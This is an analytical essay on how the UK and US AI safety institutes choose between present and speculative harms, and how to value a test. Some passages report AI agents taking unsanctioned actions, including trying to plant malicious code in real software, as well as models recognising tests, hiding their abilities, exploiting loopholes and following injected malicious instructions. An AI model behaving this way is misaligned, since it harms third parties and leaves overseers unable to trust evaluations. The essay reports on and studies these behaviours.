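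AISI and CAISI run their own tests, so Garcia and Siegel Singh overstate the problem when they write that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by developers or by testers that developers select. Their concern about independence is still reasonable, because both institutes need a developer's consent to test a model before release.

The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face the same political pressure. A White House that could pause CAISI's reports might also influence who is accredited. The opt-in fee is another weakness, because the least careful developers could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law demanded an accredited audit.

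The main objection to starting now is that accreditation could lock in weak methods. An accrediting body would have to base its requirements on methods that testers still dispute. If it used the network's guidance, it could accredit a firm that runs question-and-answer tests well but has never contained an agent. Once firms had bought software and trained staff to meet the requirements, and developers had prepared their models for the same tests, both would have a financial reason to oppose a better test. A developer could also use an accredited audit as a defence in court after an accident, even if the test had missed the danger.

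This is a good argument against accrediting particular tests, but a weaker one against accrediting the firms that run them. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires competent staff, good records and evidence that the laboratory's methods work. NIST already accredits laboratories in other fields. For AI, the accrediting body could give every applicant the same model with a hidden flaw and see which firms found it. It could repeat the exercise every two years with a newer model and a different flaw. Firms with outdated methods would then lose their accreditation, even if nobody had agreed on the ideal test.

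## How public effort is divided between present harms and uncertain future ones

Researchers can measure some harms from AI much better than others, and no institute has enough staff to study them all. A harm is measurable if it has already happened and experts agree on how to measure it. People can then count it, as a bank counts money lost to fraud. A question is speculative if nobody can point to an agreed case of the harm, or if there is no agreed way to measure it. A speculative question may still concern a likely or very serious harm.

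| Harm | Has it occurred? | Is there an agreed measure? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images of child abuse | Yes | Yes, though the count depends on where analysts look |
| Fraud | Yes | For total losses, but not for AI's share |
| Cyberattack | Yes | For models' skill in tests, but not for damage |
| Bias | Yes | No, because reasonable measures conflict |
| Mass persuasion | Shifts of opinion in experiments, but no election known to have turned on them | For changes in attitude, but not for effects on society |
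| Loss of human control | Small incidents during tests | For some of the skills involved, but not for the risk |
| Biological misuse | No publicly confirmed case | For models' knowledge, but not for the chance of an attack |
| Moral status of AI systems | Unknown | No |

Harm to children comes closest to passing both tests. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and helps to remove it, found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The total depends partly on where the analysts search and what the public reports, according to the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. But open-source video models also became much more widely available in 2025,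 so a large part of the increase is probably real.

British banks put their customers' fraud losses in 2024 at about £1.2 billion, but nobody knows how much of that involved AI, because fraudsters hide their methods. AISI therefore measured how much models could help fraudsters. In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, it ran more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 text models on romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of a chief executive. Police experts helped write the scoring rules.

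About 88% of the answers contained little that a fraudster could use directly. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. AISI didn't test fake voices or videos, so the study probably understates what AI contributes to fraud.

Criminals and spies have also used AI in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. Damage from cybercrime in general is very hard to measure. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveyed 27 estimates and found that they ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

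Bias poses a different problem because two sensible measures of it can give opposite answers. Suppose a lender's software flags applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 50 of every 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 would. The software catches 60% of future defaulters in each group, and 75% of its flags are correct in each, so it treats the groups equally by those measures. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 applicants in group A who would repay (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). If the groups default at different rates, imperfect software can't make all three measures equal, so someone has to decide which matters most, and that choice is as much political as technical.

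Researchers can measure persuasion in experiments, but these can't show whether AI has changed the result of an election. AISI's persuasion study had more than 76,000 participants, according to Beaumont, and found that larger models shifted people's political opinions more. Yet in another AISI experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the web.

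AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory plans for work with viruses. Compared with those who had only the internet, those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. Making a weapon takes much more than a feasible plan, and there is no agreed method for estimating the probability of an attack from a result like this.

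AISI studies loss of control by testing models for the skills they would need to escape it. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. These tasks don't measure whether a model would use such skills against people's wishes, which is much harder to test.

The most speculative question is whether an AI system could have moral status, meaning interests that matter for their own sake, for instance because it can suffer. Theories of consciousness differ on what would count as evidence. A model's own statements don't settle the question, because developers train models on what people have written about their feelings.

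### What AISI works on

AISI doesn't publish its spending or staff numbers for each risk, so outsiders have to infer its priorities from its plans, publications and grants. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Other criteria are whether the most advanced models make a risk much worse and whether a government research body is well placed to provide solutions. The criteria don't include whether a harm has already occurred.

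The agenda lists six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Together they at least partly cover every harm in the table except bias and moral status. Fraud comes under criminal misuse, and loss of control under autonomous systems. AISI also studies how people use AI now. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, it found that a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

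Child abuse images were only an "emerging area" in the agenda, but AISI has done more on them since. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes the precautions it published with Thorn, a child safety organisation, for developers and for websites that host models. Testing had been difficult because creating such images is illegal even for researchers. AISI helped shape a bill that would let authorised organisations test models under strict conditions. Narayan (2026), a minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the bill would also make it a crime to possess or supply software designed to generate the images.

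AISI's blog roughly shows the balance. Of its 41 listed posts from February to October 2026, about eleven are mainly about models that misbehave or evade oversight, eight are about hacking ability, two are about biology, and one is about fraud. Posts are a poor measure of effort, since a large secret project may produce none. AISI withholds all details of its dual-use science work from the agenda, so biology probably takes up much more of its time than two posts suggest.

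Grants are the only part of the work with published sums:

| Programme | Total | Size of each grant | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, awarded April 2025 | Up to £4 million for 20 projects | Up to £200,000 | Misinformation, workers' skills, healthcare, privacy |
| Challenge Fund, opened March 2025 | £5 million | Up to £200,000 | Critical infrastructure, misuse, human oversight |
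| Alignment Project, awarded February 2026 | £27 million for 60 projects | £50,000 to £1 million | Keeping advanced AI under human control and doing what people intend |

The systemic grants are the closest to present harms. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists projects on disinformation during security incidents, the use of AI in hospitals, and the threat to privacy from cameras in wearable devices. The Challenge Fund mixes present and future risks. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the fund prioritises research that would not happen without the money.

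The Alignment Project accounts for £27 million of the £36 million in the table, and it mostly funds research on systems more capable than today's. The £27 million overstates what the British government spends on the subject, because other governments, charities and companies contributed. OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's funding, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

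The balance could also change quickly. When AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. AISI now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### How Britain dropped bias and free speech

In February 2025, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and share a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

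Ten days later, Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better matched what the team had always worked on. He said his department dealt with bias through two other programmes: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check that the systems they use are safe and reliable. He added in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025).

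Critics saw the AI Safety Institute's decision to drop its focus on bias as a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he also warned that scandals over biased systems could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. The department answered that bias and free speech had "never been priorities" for the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

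The department's description of the institute's work was mostly right. The institute's first technical results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards. But the critics were right that the government had promised broader work. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones.

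The programmes that were supposed to cover bias are also small. The Fairness Innovation Challenge offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, less than 1% of AISI's budget for 2025–26. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page lists AISI as part of the Cabinet Office, so if the bias programmes stayed in the science department, they no longer report to the same minister as AISI.

The change was narrower than some critics suggested. AISI still studies persuasion and emotional dependence. Seven weeks after changing its name, it announced the systemic grants, which include projects on misinformation and workers.

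### What CAISI works on

The Commerce Department says the "demonstrable risks" in CAISI's duties include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" seems to mean that testers can show the relevant ability in a laboratory. It can't mean that the harm has already happened, because nobody has publicly confirmed a biological attack that used AI. The duties don't mention fraud, harm to children or bias, and they don't mention loss of control either.

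Most of the evaluations CAISI publishes are of Chinese models. Every assessment of a particular developer's models on NIST's list of the centre's work since June 2025 concerns a Chinese company. The 2026 assessments covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A separate page, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, covers another Chinese model from November 2025.

CAISI's autumn 2025 report on DeepSeek covered commercial rivalry as well as security. It compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Of these, only security is clearly a safety matter.

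The centre found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions. Testing models for political slant resembles the work on free speech that British ministers had ruled out for AISI a few months earlier.

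Some findings on Chinese models are more favorable. NIST reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, though anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

The published reports probably make CAISI look more interested in China than it is. A handful of reports can't account for most of the centre's 40-plus evaluations, and it rarely publishes what it finds in American developers' models. A breakdown of those tests by risk, even without the results, would show its priorities much better.

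### Who deals with the other harms

Regulators and prosecutors handle most of the harms that the institutes don't cover. They usually act after someone complains and, unlike AISI and CAISI, they can demand documents and seek penalties.

In the United States, the main body is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The system had wrongly flagged customers, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

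The FTC planned for about 1,100 staff in fiscal 2026, far more than CAISI has. But those staff also deal with mergers, telemarketing and false advertising, and the FTC doesn't set out a separate budget for AI.

State attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer and civil rights laws. In 2025 Massachusetts obtained a $2.5 million settlement from the student lender Earnest over claims that its automated lending decisions disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had harmed children, and California opened an investigation into sexualised images made with xAI's Grok. These cases depend on each state's priorities, so the same conduct may lead to a lawsuit in only some states.

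Britain divides the work by subject:

| Regulator | Harms it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | Misuse of personal data | Investigation of X and xAI over Grok, opened February 2026 |
| Ofcom | Illegal and harmful content online | Investigation of X over sexualised images made with Grok, opened January 2026 |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Market power and unfair treatment of consumers | Decision in October 2025 that lets it set rules for Google's search business, including AI summaries |

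Ofcom said in 2025 that it had around 60 AI experts, some of whom build tools for the regulator itself, compared with just over 100 technical staff at AISI. In February 2024 the government promised regulators £10 million between them to prepare for AI. AISI's budget for 2025–26 alone was more than six times that. These figures understate the regulators' capacity, because they can also use their ordinary lawyers and investigators on AI cases. Still, the funding gap suggests that ministers found it easier to fund a new institute than to add AI specialists to existing regulators.

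Regulators do not cover every harm. When the Grok investigations began, Britain's Online Safety Act covered chatbots only in certain situations, such as when they searched the web or when users shared the chatbot's output with one another. The Act might not apply if a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice in a private conversation. Bias is also hard for a regulator to detect, since a rejected job applicant seldom learns that software made the decision and so has no reason to complain.

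### How questions become measurable

Hacking ability shows how quickly a question about AI can stop being speculative. In 2023, the idea that AI models would match expert hackers was only a forecast. The best models AISI tested late that year completed fewer than 9% of tasks suited to an apprentice. In 2025, AISI tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. By July 2026, AISI was running such tests routinely enough to track how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones.

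The forecasts also needed frequent revision. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

Those two models also completed nearly everything in AISI's test set, which had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, even with a low token limit. Once models get nearly everything right, a test can't measure how much better the next one is. A later version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI is now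 building harder ranges with active defences, because hacking ability could otherwise become difficult to measure again.

AISI has also started to look for evidence of loss of control in the models it tests. In December 2025 it reported that it had searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about deliberately underperforming. It also said it knew of no model that had tried to copy itself without being told to.

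In July 2026, an agent tried to plant malicious code in real software. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The incident is an example of the harm, but the rate of one run in 12 is a poor measure of it, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI doesn't know when the agent identified the people it was dealing with as real.

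Two months later, in September, AISI reported that in a repeatable set of simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI can now compare models on this behaviour, but other institutes have not yet agreed that its simulation is the right way to measure it.

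## Deciding what to test first

An institute with a fixed staff has to rank its questions, because hours its testers spend on biological weapons can't be spent on fraud. Disagreements over the ranking are partly about values, such as how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a certain but smaller harm. They are also partly about whether a proposed test could change anyone's decision, which an institute can calculate.

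### Known victims and rare catastrophes

One argument for putting present harms first is that their victims are known and the safeguards against them can be checked. People are losing their savings to fraud now, and a bank can usually tell within a year or two whether a new safeguard has reduced the losses. If no biological attack happens, nobody can check in the same way whether a safeguard prevented one. An institute that works on present harms therefore finds out sooner when its work isn't helping.

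Some critics add a political argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the idea that AI could end humanity is mainly an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. A milder 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and criticises the editorial.

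*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. In one version, this talk makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms. That version requires that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the extra investment reduced the effort on present harms. The second step is doubtful, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

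People who want to test for catastrophic risks first argue that society can learn from fraud because it happens every day, but may get no second chance after a disaster. A good record is also weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. The earlier successes were one reason engineers neglected the safety warnings.

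Public bodies also have an economic reason to work on catastrophes. Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies underinvest in safety because they are racing one another and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. A bank that has to refund customers for fraud will pay to study it, but no company could cover the losses from a pandemic. The argument also applies to some present harms, though. When a lender's software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, so the lender has little reason to look for the error.

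The weakness of the catastrophe-first view is that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any project. If a disaster would cost £1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to an expected loss of £1 million, and an inventive researcher could propose a hundred such disasters. A large potential loss also doesn't mean that anyone knows how to test for the disaster.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and the two do overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make later catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, a government would find it harder to contain an engineered virus if AI-generated falsehoods had already weakened trust in health advice. An institute can look for tests that cover both kinds of risk. Tests of hacking ability are the obvious example,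 because the same skills could be used to empty a bank account or shut down a power station. But in most cases, an institute still has to choose one project over another.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Researchers can test the distraction argument, at least as it applies to the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. They published their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

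The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups read about different topics in the same style.

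Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points.

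The second experiment contains the best evidence for distraction. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After an adjustment for the number of hypotheses, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all groups in that experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

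Hoes and Gilardi's finding therefore makes it hard to claim that frightening headlines stop ordinary people from caring about bias or fraud, but they did not study ministers or budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, notes that their finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Money an institute spends on studying one risk is not available for another, even if the public worries about both. Britain took bias out of AISI's remit, which shows that a government can drop a present harm from an institute's work, though nothing in the public record shows that talk of extinction caused the decision.

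### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society through the ways people and organisations use it, as earlier technologies did. They are most concerned about large, gradual harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, and they reject the choice between focusing on present victims and focusing on a sudden catastrophe.

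Narayanan and Kapoor also define a speculative risk more narrowly than the preceding section did. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war does not meet this definition, because no measurement today can show whether leaders will start one in ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal with disastrous results, as speculative, like the asteroid strike.

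This definition is a good argument for testing, because research on a question like the one about the asteroid can end the uncertainty. But they think research has focused too much on what models can do and too little on what happens afterwards. They point out that nobody knows much about how criminals and hostile states use AI. An institute that took their advice would move some testers from measuring models' hacking skill to studying actual attacks.

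Their main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from any shock, including ones nobody predicted. Much of this involves "no regret" policies that would help whether or not AI turns out to be extraordinary, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. A government can also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps protect against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

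In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, falls on someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses the normal process of government. Voluntary tests before release score low on this scale. Although Narayanan and Kapoor are leading sceptics of catastrophic risk, they see a use for institutes like AISI and CAISI because they think such tests, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

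*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to the argument on the grounds that gradual effects don't prove AI is like past technologies, since something unprecedented could also begin slowly. A review in the law journal Jotwell is more sympathetic but notes that the argument doesn't apply to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also assumes that a system which ignored the limits on its task would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with serious ones. Agents did fail during tests in July 2026, as the essay predicted, but the failures affected real companies and people. This weakens the assumption, because a trial run is much less reassuring if it can cause the harm it is meant to detect.

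Resilience is also hard to put into practice, as its supporters admit. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the US government is bad at all three. A hospital may take years to replace old software, while open-weight models have been matching leading closed models' hacking skills within four to seven months. The hospital can use testing to learn which weakness to fix first, so the two approaches depend on each other.

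### Evidence before rules

Other researchers want governments to have good evidence of a risk before imposing strict rules. According to Casper and colleagues, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt policies that require heavy commitment. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

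The best argument for this position is that a bad rule is hard to remove. A government that restricted models because of a faulty test could keep useful tools from doctors and programmers for years, and might still miss a dangerous model. Asking for evidence of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine, is also reasonable.

Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they catch a model's openly hostile remarks about a group more often than its subtler bias. New kinds of harm also produce no evidence until they happen.

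They also warn that calls for more evidence have been used to delay action. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry affiliations. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

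The comparison with tobacco shows why a company might ask for delay, but it doesn't show that every request for evidence is a delaying tactic. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. There is no comparable finding on whether AI makes a biological attack more likely, so someone who asks for more evidence may be right that it is missing.

Casper and colleagues resolve much of the dispute by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a company may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules govern how it works and what it reports, as a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet does. A lack of evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce that evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, the first of which is for governments to create institutes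 that study risks and evaluate systems. They answer the objection that these measures would burden companies by pointing out that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most expensive ones.

The two camps disagree less about testing than their rhetoric suggests. The danger for an institute is requiring evidence too early. A minister can sensibly ask for proof before banning a model, but if the minister also asks for proof before paying for a test, the institute will study only harms that others have already documented.

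*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations and so doesn't say how to resolve the dilemma.

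The assessment has also had to set priorities. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues expect other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover the broader concerns. This change supports the concern about distraction better than public opinion does, although Bengio and colleagues announced it and gave their reasons.

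Testing is the obvious way out of the dilemma because it produces evidence before anyone is harmed. But Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. An institute therefore needs a way to judge whether an imperfect test is worth running.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because someone ran a test first. Health economists use it to decide which medical uncertainties deserve more research, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as well established there. The calculation compares two expected losses:

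Value of a test = expected loss without the test − expected loss with the test

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The value of perfect information assumes that the test always gives the right answer, while the value of sample information applies to a real study, which can be wrong. The cost of the study is then subtracted.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model will lead to an accident costing £1,000 million. A safeguard would prevent the accident but cost £20 million, perhaps because it delays the release. Without a test, the regulator expects to lose £10 million by doing nothing (1% of £1,000 million) and £20 million by using the safeguard, so it does nothing.

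A £20 million safeguard against an accident that would cost £1,000 million is worthwhile only if the chance of the accident is above 2%. A useful test must therefore be able to raise the regulator's estimate above 2%.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. It is easiest to follow with 1,000 similar models, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are safe:

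1. The test flags 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 99 of the 990 safe ones, which makes 107 alarms.
2. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. This is well above 2%, so the regulator uses the safeguard.
3. The 107 safeguards cost £2,140 million. The two dangerous models that the test missed cost £2,000 million.
4. The total is £4,140 million, or £4.14 million per model.

The test reduces the expected loss from £10 million to £4.14 million, so it is worth £5.86 million. Even if it cost an institute hundreds of thousands of pounds to run, it would be worth far more than it cost.

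A weaker test for the same danger might catch 60% of dangerous models and raise false alarms for 30% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, it would flag 6 dangerous models and 297 safe ones. A flagged model would then have a 6 in 303 chance of being dangerous, or 1.98%, which is just too low to justify the safeguard. If the regulator acted on the alarms anyway, the average loss per model would be £10.06 million, slightly more than the loss from doing nothing. A sensible regulator would therefore ignore the result, so the test has no value.

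In the next example, the harm is much smaller, at £50 million, but much more likely, with a 90% chance. The safeguard still costs £20 million. Doing nothing would lose £45 million on average, so the regulator uses the safeguard without a test. Even the better of the two tests couldn't change that decision, because after an all-clear the chance of harm would still be 67%, and the expected loss of about £33 million would still be more than the safeguard costs.

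| Harm, in £ million | Test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 1,000 | Perfect | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 1% chance of 1,000 | Catches 80%, 10% false alarms | 10 | 4.14 | 5.86 |
| 1% chance of 1,000 | Catches 60%, 30% false alarms | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% chance of 50 | Perfect | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 90% chance of 50 | Catches 80%, 10% false alarms | 20 | 20 | 0 |

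For the common harm, the government should spend its money on enforcement. A company that skips the safeguard saves £20 million but exposes the public to an expected loss of £45 million, so an inspector who makes it comply prevents a net expected loss of £25 million. A harm can therefore deserve a lot of public money but very little of a testing institute's time. Tests can still help with a common harm when officials don't know which of several safeguards works.

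The first three rows of the table cover the same danger, but the value of the test ranges from nothing to £9.8 million. The priority of a speculative question should therefore depend on the quality of the test as well as the size of the harm. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), which presents a method for choosing AI trials, stresses that the value of a perfect test is only an upper limit. An institute that ranked its projects by that limit would give the weak test the same priority as the good one.

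With these costs and a 1% chance of harm, a test is worth running only if the rate at which it catches dangerous models is more than about 2.02 times its false-alarm rate. The ratio is 8 for the good test and 2 for the weak one, so a modest improvement would make the weak test worth running. If its false-alarm rate fell from 30% to 20%, for example, it would be worth £1.9 million. When an important question has only a weak test, an institute should therefore spend money on improving the test before running it on every new model.

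Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a test's value. In this example, a test that declared every model safe would be right 99% of the time but useless, while the good test is right only about 90% of the time. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) studies a related problem and gives laboratories a way to calculate how bad a wrong choice could still be, given how often an evaluation method has agreed with reality. The result is a worst case and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

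If half the dangerous models that the good test would have caught recognised it and hid their abilities, the test would catch only 40% of all dangerous models, and its value would fall from £5.86 million to £1.94 million. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats tests for dangerous abilities as giving a lower bound on what models can do. This is a useful way to read a reassuring result, because the model may be able to do more than the test showed.

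### Where the calculation fails

The calculation requires a probability, and experts on AI risk often disagree about it by a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates because they are personal judgements. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident from millions of past ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but there is no comparable record or precise model for AI catastrophe.

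The disagreement matters less for some tests than others. The table changes only the chance of harm and keeps the £1,000 million harm, the £20 million safeguard and the good test the same.

| Chance of harm | Decision without a test | Value of the test, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 0 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 5.86 |
| 2% | Either | 13.72 |
| 5% | Use the safeguard | 7.30 |
| 10% | Use the safeguard | 0 |

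The test is worth most when the decision to use the safeguard is close. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% wouldn't pay for the test, because they would dismiss an alarm as false. Someone who puts it at 10% wouldn't pay either, because they would use the safeguard even after an all-clear. An institute that knows only that the chance is between 0.5% and 5% can still be confident that the test is worth something.

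Iskandar recommends reporting this kind of range instead of a single figure, and *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly suggests that evaluators say "between 25% and 50%" when they can't defend 40%. Officials then need a rule for acting on a range, and a cautious one is to judge each option by its worst expected result. If the range runs from 0.1% to 5%, the test reduces the worst expected loss from £20 million to £12.7 million. If the range extends to 10%, the worst expected loss from acting on the test is £23.4 million, so a cautious official would use the safeguard without waiting for a result.

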